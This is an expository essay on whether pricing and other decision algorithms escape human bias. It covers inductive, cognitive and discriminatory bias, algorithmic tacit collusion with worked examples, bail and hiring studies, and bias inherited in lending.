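# Inductive Bias and the Claim That Algorithms Are Free of Human Bias in Pricing and Other Economic Decisions

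## What bias means, and how high prices are measured

Some lawyers and economists argue that computer programs lack the biases of human managers, so prices set by programs will stay high more reliably than prices set by people. Others answer that every program that learns from data has some bias. The two sides often mean different things by "bias".

Pricing software is now common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which over a third of the vendors had automated their prices by 2015. There are three kinds of pricing program. A fixed pricing rule is a set of if-then instructions that the seller chooses in advance, such as "match the cheapest rival, but never go below 12 dollars". A self-learning program is given a goal, usually profit, and develops its own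 pricing method by trying prices and recording what they earn. The most studied learning method is Q-learning, a form of trial and error. A language model is a general text-producing system that is given the market's recent history and an instruction in plain words, and outputs a price. Research on collusion has concentrated on self-learning programs and, lately, on language models, although *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed rules remain far more common in online retail.

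### Three senses of the word

In *Why we need biased AI*, Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) find that all uses of "bias" in AI research share the idea of a tilt towards some value or a departure from some standard. The standard varies by field. They distinguish three senses of "bias", each of which has a counterpart in pricing.

Discriminatory bias is a departure from fairness in which a system treats a group of people worse, or produces worse outcomes for them, without justification. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) compares the premiums that 34 car insurers in Illinois quoted in minority zip codes with those they quoted in white zip codes of similar risk. Every insurer failed this test, and the extra cost in minority zip codes ranged from $34 to $158 a year. A second test checked whether the insurers' rating factors act as stand-ins for race. The usual formula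 flagged none of the 34 companies and a corrected one flagged 16, so a finding of discriminatory bias depends on how it is tested. The data describe neighbourhoods, not individual drivers, and Huang and Hooker present their figures to illustrate the method, not to judge any one company.

A program can charge people different prices without being biased in this sense. *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) defines price discrimination as charging buyers different prices for the same goods according to what they are willing to pay. A seller can do that without treating one ethnic group or sex worse than another.

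A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a standard of rational choice. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is well documented among people who sell their homes. The price an owner paid for a flat does not affect what buyers will pay for it now, so a rational seller would ignore it. Genesove and Mayer (2001), in *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, found that condominium owners in downtown Boston in the 1990s who stood to sell below their purchase price asked for more than other sellers did, by 25 to 35 percent of the gap between their purchase price and the expected selling price. On a flat bought for 200,000 dollars and now worth 160,000, that adds 10,000 to 14,000 dollars to the asking price. These owners also sold for somewhat more, by 3 to 18 percent of the gap, but took longer to sell. Using more recent Danish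 data, Andersen, Badarinza and colleagues (2022), in *Reference Dependence in the Housing Market*, estimate that a loss on the purchase price affects households about 2.5 times as much as a gain.

In Boston the human bias raised asking prices, and a program without it would have set lower ones. So we can't predict from the absence of cognitive bias alone whether prices will rise or fall when a program replaces a person. Buyers have cognitive biases too. Strulov-Shlain's *More than a Penny's Worth* reports that shoppers respond to a one-cent rise from a price that ends in 99 as if it were a rise of more than 20 cents. A program can profit from that bias without having it, by settling on 4.99 because 4.99 sells well.

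Inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. For example, a program that has recorded sales at prices of 10 and 12 may have to estimate sales at 15. A straight line and any number of curves pass through the two recorded points, and a linear model uses the line. "Bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner without such assumptions could not generalise.

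A program's assumptions can still affect prices. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analyse programs built on the assumption that a firm's sales depend only on its own price. Each program fits a straight line to the firm's past prices and sales, then charges the price that would earn the most if that line were true. But sales also depend on rivals' prices. When rivals' prices rise together with the firm's own, the firm loses few customers. Because the program leaves out rivals' prices, its fitted line then understates how much customers respond to the firm's own price, and the program sets that price too high. Baek and colleagues prove that when every firm in a market uses such a program, prices can end up above the competitive level, and from some starting points at the level a monopolist would choose.

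People who call programs free of human bias mean cognitive bias. Gal and Padilla (2024), in *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms on Optimal Competition*, describe algorithms as "devoid of ego or emotions". The competition lawyers Ezrachi and Stucke, in a passage reprinted in Business Insider's *When Robots Collude*, write that a market of similar algorithms "does not suffer from behavioral biases". Learning theorists who call bias unavoidable mean inductive bias. Antitrust writers who discuss "algorithmic bias" often mean neither. Massarotto (2023), in *What Is Algorithmic Bias and Why Antitrust Agencies Should Care?*, observes that people usually use the word for racial or gender bias. The same program could be free of loss aversion, depend on a crude assumption about demand, and overcharge some neighbourhoods, so proving that it has one of these biases does not show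 whether it has the others.

### Competitive price, monopoly price and the temptation between them

Economists use two benchmarks to judge whether prices are high. At the competitive price, also called the Nash price, no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit, and is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. Any price above the competitive price is called supra-competitive.

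Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studies language models in a simulated market that is small enough to work through by hand. Four sellers each offer one product, which costs 1 to make. In every round all four set their prices at the same moment, and buyers divide themselves among the four products and a fifth choice, which is to buy nothing. The share of buyers that seller $i$ attracts is

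$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}$$

where $p_i$ is its price, the 2 stands for the quality of each product, and the 0.25 for how different the products are in buyers' eyes. A cheaper seller gains buyers but never all of them, because some prefer a rival's product. Profit is the share of buyers times the margin, $p_i - 1$.

With these numbers, the competitive price is 1.33 and each seller earns 0.0815. If one seller alone cuts its price to 1.25, it attracts more buyers but makes too little on each, and its profit falls to 0.078. If it alone raises its price to 1.45, it loses too many buyers and earns 0.076. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each seller earns 0.20, about two and a half times the competitive profit, even though nearly a quarter of buyers buy nothing.

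Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05, the price that is best for them as a group, and one of them cuts to 1.50. Its share of buyers rises from 19 to 68 percent and its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The profit of each of the other three falls to 0.08, slightly below what it would have earned under full competition. Every seller has the same incentive to cut its price in every round, and if the market opened only once, none would have a reason not to.

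Repetition changes the sum. If the rivals answer the cut by going down to 1.33, the seller that broke ranks earns 0.08 a round where it used to earn 0.20. It gained 0.14 once and now forgoes 0.12 every round, so two rounds of competitive prices cost it more than the cut brought in, provided that it cares about those later rounds. Economists express how much it cares with a discount factor, $\delta$, the weight of profit one round ahead relative to profit now. If a cut would bring competitive prices for ever after, holding the high price pays as long as

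$$\delta \;\geq\; \frac{\pi^D - \pi^M}{\pi^D - \pi^N} \;=\; \frac{0.34 - 0.20}{0.34 - 0.08} \;\approx\; 0.54$$

where $\pi^D$ is the profit from the cut, $\pi^M$ the monopoly profit and $\pi^N$ the competitive profit. (A cut to 1.50 is not quite the most tempting one. A seller that stops at about 1.60 earns 0.36, which moves the threshold to 0.56.) Calvano and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.40 in the two-seller version of the same market. With fewer sellers, less patience is enough.

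Competitors need more than patience to coordinate. Gal and Padilla restate three conditions that the economist George Stigler named in 1964. The sellers must reach common terms, be able to detect departures from them, and be able to threaten credible punishment. Reaching common terms is hard because theory allows many possible outcomes. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*). In the four-seller market, for example, prices of 1.60, 1.80 and 2.05 could all hold, and the theorem does not determine which one the sellers will reach.

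Sellers who agree on prices by talking to each other form a cartel. In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement or communication. This usage is standard in economics; *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) likewise describes an ability to coordinate without explicit agreement. Each seller chooses what is most profitable for itself, knowing that the others will respond. Such conduct may fall outside antitrust law, which generally requires an agreement.

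Some economists do not count high prices alone as collusion. Joseph Harrington defines collusion by the sellers' strategies, which reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting, and he treats the high price as the result. A pricing rule that keeps prices high while rivals do and cuts them when a rival undercuts is a reward-and-punishment strategy. Calvano and colleagues take the same view for a practical reason. Overpricing sustained by well-chosen threats of punishment is likely to last. Sellers may also overcharge because their software has failed to find the most profitable price, but a firm would probably soon stop using software that failed badly. The programs that Baek and colleagues analyse do not meet Harrington's definition, because only a wrong estimate of demand keeps their prices high.

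One way to test whether threats of punishment keep prices high is to use programs that have no memory of past prices or give no weight to future profit. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting, and a program that gives no weight to future profit is not deterred by later punishment. If prices stay high in either case, threats cannot be the explanation. Researchers call high prices among programs without memory "spurious" collusion, and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists it among at least three related phenomena called algorithmic collusion. Much of the disagreement over pricing programs comes from people using the term for different phenomena.

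### The collusion index

Comparing one market with another takes a common scale. The collusion index, which Lee takes over from Calvano and colleagues, is the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit that the sellers capture:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller. The index is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit. If the four sellers average 0.15 each, then

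$$\Delta = \frac{0.15 - 0.0815}{0.2011 - 0.0815} \approx 0.57$$

and they have captured 57 percent of what perfect coordination could add. The same 0.57 could come from sellers who threaten each other or from programs that misjudge demand, because profit is the only thing that enters the formula.

Profit also does not rise in proportion to price. When all four sellers charge about 1.64, which is 43 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, each earns about 0.15. Profit rises quickly at first and levels off near the monopoly price, so a profit index of 0.90 corresponds to a price of about 1.87, well below the monopoly price of 2.05.

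Low values need more care, because profit also falls when prices overshoot the monopoly level. If all four sellers charged 3.00, some 93 percent of buyers would buy nothing, each seller would earn 0.03, and the index would come out at about −0.40. Read carelessly, that looks like fierce competition, in a market where the few remaining buyers pay more than twice the competitive price. Lee therefore reports a second index beside the first, with average prices in place of profits:

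$$\Delta^p = \frac{\bar{p} - p^N}{p^M - p^N}$$

At a price of 3.00 it stands at 2.3, which leaves no doubt about the direction of the error.

A small positive index may result solely from which prices the programs can choose. Calvano and colleagues let their programs choose among 15 fixed prices, none of them equal to the competitive price. If two sellers both charged the lowest available price above the competitive one, the index would be about 0.12 without any collusion.

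## The view that algorithms escape human bias

The best evidence that programs escape human bias comes from courts and hiring offices, where researchers can compare a program's decisions with those of the people who normally make them. Some competition lawyers believe that pricing programs also escape human bias, but this worries them.

In *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, distinguishes two sources of error in official decisions. One is bias, which pushes judgments in one direction, and the other is noise, unwanted variability such as two officials deciding the same case differently, or one official deciding it differently on different days. A program that applies one fixed rule has no noise, because it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. Language models that choose their words partly at random are an exception. Sunstein also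 argues that algorithms can counteract or even eliminate cognitive biases, because they use statistical predictors where people use mental shortcuts. Programs are also easier to test. A researcher can run one on ten thousand past cases, change a single fact in each and run it again, which would be impractical with a judge.

### Bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained a program to make this prediction from information that judges have at the hearing, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. The program did not receive the defendant's race.

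Past records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released, so researchers can't directly count the crimes that would follow if a program chose whom to jail. Kleinberg and colleagues get around part of this problem by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The program can take the lenient judge's 90, whose later conduct is on record, and select the ten with the highest predicted risk to jail. Researchers can then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the program's 80 committed crimes, the program chose better than the strict judge.

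In a simulation of a full switch to the program, crime falls by up to 24.8 percent if the program jails as many people as judges do. If the crime rate is instead held at the judges' level, the program jails up to 42 percent fewer people. These figures involve some guesswork, because the program would release some people whom judges jailed. Judges may also have aims that the program doesn't account for, such as preventing violent crime in particular or avoiding racial inequity. But neither aim easily explains the gap between the program and the judges, because the simulated program reduces every category of crime, including violent crime, and can do so while lowering the share of African Americans and Hispanics in jail. A second, national dataset gives similar results.

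In *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (2019), Sunstein attributes much of the judges' poor performance to current offense bias, the tendency to give too much weight to the present charge. Judges treat high-risk defendants as low-risk if the charge is minor, and low-risk defendants as high-risk if it is serious. Sunstein considers this bias related to availability bias, in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The program also uses the current charge, but gives it only the weight that past outcomes justify.

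Noise explains more of the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a program to predict the judges' own decisions rather than what defendants went on to do. The program did better than the judges. Whatever influenced the judges beyond the file, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, misled them more than it helped.

Two of the same researchers, Ludwig and Mullainathan, later identified part of what misled the judges. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or heavy-faced in their police photographs, even after the researchers allowed for race, skin colour and demographics. Sunstein describes this work in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, and points out that nobody would know of the judges' habit without the help of an algorithm.

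A program can also quantify the tradeoff between crime and detention that judges make without stating it. In a summary of his article, *Algorithms, Correcting Biases* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019), Sunstein reports that a program set to produce the same crime rate as the judges' decisions would jail 40.8 percent fewer black defendants and 44.6 percent fewer Hispanic defendants. Officials could also set a different balance and see what would result. Sunstein limits his defense to well-designed programs. He concedes that people could build algorithms that display cognitive biases, and that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination if their inputs, or the outcomes they predict, already contain it.

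### Hiring experiments

The bail results come from a simulation on past cases, but in hiring, researchers have run experiments with real applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment firm that was filling entry-level customer service jobs. ERE's *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study* (2025) reports that the jobs were in the Philippines. According to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer that talks with applicants, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two.

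Applicants in the AI group were 12 percent more likely to receive a job offer. An earlier abstract of the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), adds that job starts rose by 18 percent and the number still employed after 30 days by 17 percent. Professional recruiters had predicted a different result. Workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive than the others.

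These numbers are weaker evidence of unbiased judgment than they look, because human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the hiring decisions in all three groups. The AI changed only the information they had. Jabarian and Henkel link the gain to consistency, because the AI's interviews were more structured and more alike, while still adapting to individual applicants, and brought out more information relevant to hiring. When recruiters each ask their own questions, some of the difference between two applicants' interviews comes from the interviewers. So the experiment supports what Sunstein says about noise but does not test what he says about cognitive bias. The AI also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7 percent of the AI's interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long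 to review its interview notes as those from human-led sessions.

*Better Together* (2025) reports two further experiments at a recruitment platform. In one, researchers kept the pool of candidates fixed and randomized whether recruiters saw a report of an AI interview. In the other, the AI interview was a required step in live hiring. Candidates whom the platform shortlisted with AI interview information passed a final human interview more often than those it shortlisted from résumés alone, by 17.5 and 20 percentage points in the two experiments. The final interviewers did not know which shortlist a candidate came from. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 8.5 and 11.8 points respectively, and the larger one is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. In live hiring, some applicants also dropped out instead of taking the AI interview. Those who completed it seem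 to have been keener to find a job, which may explain part of the gain there.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* offers a reason why a program trained on biased decisions may copy less of the bias than a sceptic would expect. Human decisions are noisy as well as biased. For example, a recruiter might usually reject applicants from little-known universities but occasionally let one through on a whim. If those applicants do well, the firm's records contain evidence against the recruiter's habit, and a program trained on those records can learn to rate such applicants higher than the recruiter did. A recruiter who was perfectly consistent in the bias would leave no such cases to learn from. The noise that Sunstein counts as a defect in people is therefore useful to a program that learns from them. In the paper's model, removing bias entirely takes extreme conditions, and a reduction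 is more plausible.

### From better decisions to higher prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2017), a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Ezrachi and Stucke expect tacit collusion among programs only in a minority of markets, where a few firms sell much the same product, can monitor each other's prices and can punish a price cut, and where neither new entrants nor powerful buyers can disrupt the arrangement. Computers help most with the punishment, because they can match a price cut at once, before the seller that made it gains more than a few customers. According to a common maxim, tacit collusion is frequent with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more. Ezrachi and Stucke think that industry-wide use of algorithms could extend it to markets with five or six.

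They also argue that tacit collusion, which needs stability, becomes more stable with algorithms because algorithms are "unlikely to exhibit human biases". A computer does not fear detection, fines or prison, and does not respond in anger. *Artificial Intelligence & Collusion* (2017), a longer article of theirs, names the biases as loss aversion, the sunk cost fallacy (persisting with something because of what one has already spent on it) and framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are described in other words). If programmers keep such biases to a minimum, the algorithm acts consistently on what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, slow and deliberate reasoning, rather than on the fast intuitions of System 1.

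In both texts Ezrachi and Stucke concede that human biases may enter the code. In the OECD note they answer that such biases will not necessarily affect decisions case by case. They seem to mean that a manager can get angry at any particular price cut, while a bias in the code works the same way every time, and rivals can learn to expect it.

Fear of prison is a sensible response to a real penalty, so it is a poor example of a cognitive bias that programs lack. Tacit collusion is also generally lawful, so a manager who practises it has little reason to fear prison. The lack of this fear matters more for cartels. Salil Mehra, a law professor at Temple University, observes in *Coming to a Mall Near You*, for Temple Law School, that the US Justice Department threatens individuals with criminal punishment to discourage price-fixing, and that this threat will not deter software.

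Anger matters more for tacit collusion, but it could either end the collusion or help sustain it. An angry manager may start a price war over a trivial discount and end the high prices. But if rivals know that a manager has a temper, they may not dare to discount at all. The effect of loss aversion is just as unclear, since loss-averse condominium owners in Boston held out for higher prices.

Mehra reaches the same conclusion as Ezrachi and Stucke but relies little on psychology. In *Antitrust and the Robo-Seller* he argues that pricing software has traits that make it better than people at holding prices above the competitive level without communication. He describes two of these traits in *US v. Topkins* (2016), a comment on the first American criminal prosecution for price-fixing in online commerce. Software detects a rival's price cut sooner than people do and makes fewer errors in assessing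 market conditions.

Others have since read a broader claim into his work. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, writes that machines replace "the human irrationality that sometimes causes cartels to unravel", and cites Mehra in support. But the sentence Sethi quotes from Mehra is about "agency slack", the room that employees have to follow their own interests instead of their employer's. A salesperson on commission who gives a good customer a secret discount undercuts the cartel, but is acting rationally. If a program sets the price, no one in the sales department can give that discount, so the cartel becomes more stable even though no cognitive bias has been removed.

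Errors alone can make a large difference. As Sethi notes, cartels can collapse because their members mistake ordinary market fluctuations for cheating. Take the market with four sellers that Lee studies, and suppose that each seller sees only its own sales. All four charge the monopoly price until one of them suspects a rival of cutting. They then charge the competitive price for $T$ rounds and return to the monopoly price. Nobody ever does cut, but in each high-price round there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that someone takes a random dip in sales for a sign of cheating. The high prices last $1/\varepsilon$ rounds on average, so the collusion index over the long run is

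$$\Delta = \frac{1/\varepsilon}{1/\varepsilon + T} = \frac{1}{1 + \varepsilon T}$$

If punishments last five rounds and one in ten high-price rounds sets off a false alarm, the index is 0.67. It rises to 0.95 if better data reduce false alarms to one in a hundred. The sellers have no cognitive bias in either case. Mehra's version of the argument therefore requires only that software read the market more accurately than people do.

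Some economists doubt that programs will collude tacitly. Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steve Tadelis, quoted in Ezrachi and Stucke's *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argue that coordination problems are hard to solve without communication even in simple games. Freedom from bias does little to solve them, because an unbiased seller still has to guess which high price the others have in mind. Ezrachi and Stucke reply that courts and competition agencies have seen durable tacit collusion in traditional industries, apparently without any communication, and that agencies block mergers to prevent it. They add that people can write the strategy into a program directly, with instructions to follow price increases and punish cuts. This is a good answer to the claim that sellers must communicate, but it isn't evidence that programs collude better than people, because the sellers in those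 traditional industries were people.

### The argument step by step

The competition-law argument can be laid out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. In some concentrated and transparent markets, sellers earn more if all of them keep prices high, and each can see and punish a rival's cut.
2. When people set the prices in such markets, cognitive bias, emotion and error often bring prices down.
3. Pricing programs have fewer of these failings.
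4. Programs do not have failings of their own that bring prices down as often.
5. Therefore, in such markets, prices stay above the competitive level more reliably when programs set them.

Ezrachi and Stucke do not state the fourth premise, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Programs can fail in ways that people would not. Sethi recounts how two sellers on Amazon priced the same biology textbook by formula. One program charged 1.27059 times the rival's price of the day before, and the other charged 0.99830 times. Each full round multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate, a 50-dollar book costs more than 23 million dollars after 55 rounds, and the actual textbook did pass that price. The formulas were free of anger and loss aversion, but they also had no check on whether anyone would pay. Multipliers with a product below 1 would have pushed the price down just as steadily.

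Evidence could test most of the argument. Economists can have people play the sellers in a laboratory market and study when and why they cut prices, to see whether bias and error lower the prices that people set. They can test a program for a cognitive bias by offering it the same choice once as a gain and once as a loss. Testing the premise about the programs' own failings requires comparing programs and people directly in identical markets. Evidence can also show whether a given industry is concentrated and transparent enough, which agencies already examine when they review mergers.

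Sunstein's optimism depends on much the same premise as this alarm, that a program makes fewer of the mistakes people make in pursuing a goal. In a bail hearing the public shares the goal, because fewer mistakes mean less crime or fewer people in jail. But the goal of a pricing program is the seller's profit, so buyers may be better off when it makes mistakes.

Pricing also differs from bail decisions because the most profitable price depends on what rivals charge, while a defendant's likelihood of fleeing doesn't depend on which program another court uses. A perfectly unbiased program will charge the competitive price if it predicts that its rivals will do so regardless of its own price. Anyone who argues that unbiased sellers will charge high prices therefore has to explain how those sellers come to expect high prices from each other.

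Mehra draws both conclusions in *Robo-Seller Prosecutions and Antitrust's Error-Cost Framework* (2017). He expects the speed and accuracy of pricing software to cut costs and make firms better competitors, and he warns against a rush to prosecute. He wrote at the time that the possibility of enhanced tacit collusion "remains theoretical".

The alarm about prices could also be justified even if programs turned out to be as biased as people. Ezrachi and Stucke's points about transparent prices and fast retaliation do not depend on how rational the sellers are, and a program with every human bias could still match a rival's discount within seconds. Schwartz (2026, Stanford Law Review) worries about gullible pricing programs and proposes that the firms using them should owe a duty of care. The programs that Baek and colleagues analyse can reach high prices because they misjudge demand, so high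 prices do not require superior reasoning.

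## The view that learned systems take over human bias

Sunstein concedes that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination, and critics of automated decisions think this problem is common. Barocas and Selbst (2014) dispute the claim that data mining removes human bias, pointing out in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* that "an algorithm is only as good as the data it works with". They write about discriminatory bias, mainly in hiring, and argue that it is almost always an unintended result of how the program learns, which makes it hard to trace and to explain to a court.

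### How human bias gets into a program

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into three categories in 1996, long before most firms used machine learning. As summarised in OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises when people use a system. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes the steps in making a hiring program and the problems that can occur at each one. Most of these problems let preexisting bias into the program.

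An employer who wants a program to find "good" applicants must first define good as something measurable, such as monthly sales or years before quitting. People can reasonably disagree about the definition, and different definitions favour different groups. A poor definition does harm even if every record is accurate. Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, mention a commercial program for predicting health needs that produced racial disparities because its designers had it predict the cost of care instead of health. If a health system spends less on black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, such a program will rate the black patients as healthier than they are.

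The program then learns from past examples, and the labels on those examples are often human judgments. If an employer has consistently rejected applicants with degrees from women's colleges or historically black colleges, a program trained on those decisions can learn to reject them too. If managers have rated disabled workers below equally productive colleagues, the program cannot detect the error because it treats the ratings as true. Johnson's *Algorithmic Bias* describes an early case at St George's Hospital Medical School, which screened applicants with a program whose author had carefully studied how the staff made their choices. In 1988, the Commission for Racial Equality found that the program unfairly rejected women and people whose names did not sound European.

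Accurate labels don't prevent bias if the sample is unrepresentative. Johnson, a philosopher, imagines a programmer who wants to predict whether people are good with computers and collects data at a public library. That day, high-school students are teaching residents of an assisted living facility to use social media. The sample contains unusually skilled young people and unusually inexperienced old people, so the program will exaggerate the effect of age. Employers' records can be skewed in a more lasting way. If a firm has hired few older workers, and the ones who did well had different backgrounds from successful younger workers, the records will contain too few successful older workers for the program to learn what made them good.

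Records can also lack the detail needed to judge some people fairly. Many employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may reveal little about skill. Members of some minorities graduate from prestigious universities less often, so a hiring program that relies on reputation overlooks a larger share of the capable applicants in those groups. Barocas and Selbst add that employers may keep using this crude measure because it is free, while better information costs money.

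The hardest cases involve proxies, which are variables that predict the target but also correlate with group membership. Evolv, which made software to predict which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can also be a proxy for race, so Evolv decided not to use it, though other companies did. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how closely a variable must track race before an employer should give it up, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it. American employment law offers limited help, because an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a group by showing that it predicts job performance. That defence fails for an inaccurate program but may succeed for one that uses an accurate proxy.

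An employer could also deliberately search for proxies to hide discrimination. Barocas and Selbst consider this less pressing, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an elaborate method.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people with equally strong credit files apply to a lender, half from group A and half from group B. The town has two districts of equal size, North and South. 80 percent of A applicants live in North, and 80 percent of B applicants live in South. The loan officers approve 90 percent of A applicants and 50 percent of B applicants, so they make 700 loans. The lender then deletes group membership from the records and trains a program to predict the officers' decisions from the credit file and the district.

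The credit files are equally strong, so only the district helps the program to predict who got a loan. The approval rates it finds are

$$P(\text{approved} \mid \text{North}) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.82$$

$$P(\text{approved} \mid \text{South}) = 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.58$$

The program therefore ranks every applicant from North above every applicant from South. If the lender again makes 700 loans, it approves all 500 applicants from North and has 200 loans left for the 500 from South. If it makes only 500 loans, no applicant from South gets one.

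| Who decides | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers, 700 loans | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Program, 700 loans | 88% | 52% | 36 points |
| Program, 500 loans | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

With 700 loans, the program nearly reproduces the officers' gap, although it has no information about groups and the officers may never have looked at an address. With 500 loans, it makes the gap much wider. The program also treats individuals differently than the officers did. Under the 700-loan policy, an A applicant in South has a 40 percent chance of a loan, down from 90 percent under the officers, while a B applicant in North is certain to get one.

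Deleting the district would remove the gap here, because the program would have only the credit files left to use. Real records contain many more possible substitutes for a group trait. Prince and Schwarcz (2023) argue that a program with plenty of data will use such substitutes if the trait helps it predict and it can't use the trait itself. Removing the obvious substitutes leads it to use less obvious ones.

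Changing the target works better in this example. If people with such credit files repay equally often in both groups, a program trained on repayment will find no difference between the districts and will ignore the district. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail program had this advantage because it learned from what released defendants went on to do. The argument that noise in human decisions helps a program unlearn human bias also holds only if the program learns from results and not from the decisions themselves.

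But the lender has repayment records only for people who received loans. After a year of lending to nobody in South, it has no new evidence that could correct its view of the district. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) describes the same danger in systems that keep learning from users' clicks and likes, where each round of feedback can reinforce a bias from the previous round.

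Ordinary language can carry human bias too. In 2017 Caliskan and colleagues studied word embeddings built from 840 billion words of web text. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Johnson reports that typically female names were closer to words about family than to words about careers, and typically African-American names were closer to unpleasant words than to pleasant ones. Psychologists had found the same associations in people. The result was historically important because the program learned these associations from how people write, without anyone labelling data or making decisions about people.

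### Evidence from mortgages

*Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) tests for discrimination in the interest rates on American mortgages that are either packaged and guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored enterprises, or insured by the Federal Housing Administration. If a borrower defaults, someone other than the lender bears most of the loss, so default risk gives the lender little reason to charge one borrower more than another. Bartlett and colleagues find that Latino and black borrowers nevertheless pay significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. They estimate that this costs minority borrowers more than 450 million dollars a year.

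They also compare conventional lenders with fintech lenders, which use online applications and automated decisions. For GSE loans, the rate gap is similar at both. For FHA loans, it is smaller at fintech lenders, both for loans issued in 2009–2015 and for refinancing loans issued in 2018–2019. If face-to-face prejudice were the only cause, the gap should have disappeared at fintech lenders in all of these loans.

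These comparisons don't show how the gap got into the fintech lenders' prices. A program could have learned it from loan officers' past rates. A program could also raise profit by charging more to borrowers who compare fewer offers. That would produce a gap between groups that differ in how much they shop around, even if the program hadn't copied anyone's prejudice.

Other researchers dispute that there is much of a gap. National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021) reports a study by Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that found little or no gap in the terms fintech lenders gave black and Hispanic borrowers, after adjusting for loan size and the factors the GSEs use to price credit risk. Part of the disagreement may be about which adjustments are fair. A small loan costs almost as much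 to process as a large one, so lenders have a business reason to charge a higher rate on it. But Bartlett and colleagues apply a rule of US fair-lending law under which only creditworthiness can justify a difference that burdens minority borrowers, and loan size is not obviously part of creditworthiness.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, study what happens when a lender replaces an older statistical model with a more flexible one. Using data on about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013, they predict default with both kinds of model. The older kind, a logit model, combines the borrower's characteristics in a fixed formula. The newer kind includes the random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture, for instance, that a low income matters more if the down payment is also small. Borrowers gain from the switch if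 the new model gives them a lower predicted risk of default than the old one did. According to the researchers' summary, also called *Predictably unequal?*, about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers gain, compared with about 50 percent of black and Hispanic borrowers.

Fuster and colleagues find that most of the change comes from the random forest's flexibility, meaning its ability to fit more complicated relationships between income, debt and default. Less of it comes from the model inferring each borrower's race from the other data. In a simulated competitive market, the new models make interest rates more unequal, both between racial groups and within them. But they would also allow some members of disadvantaged groups to get a mortgage when they would have been refused under the old model.

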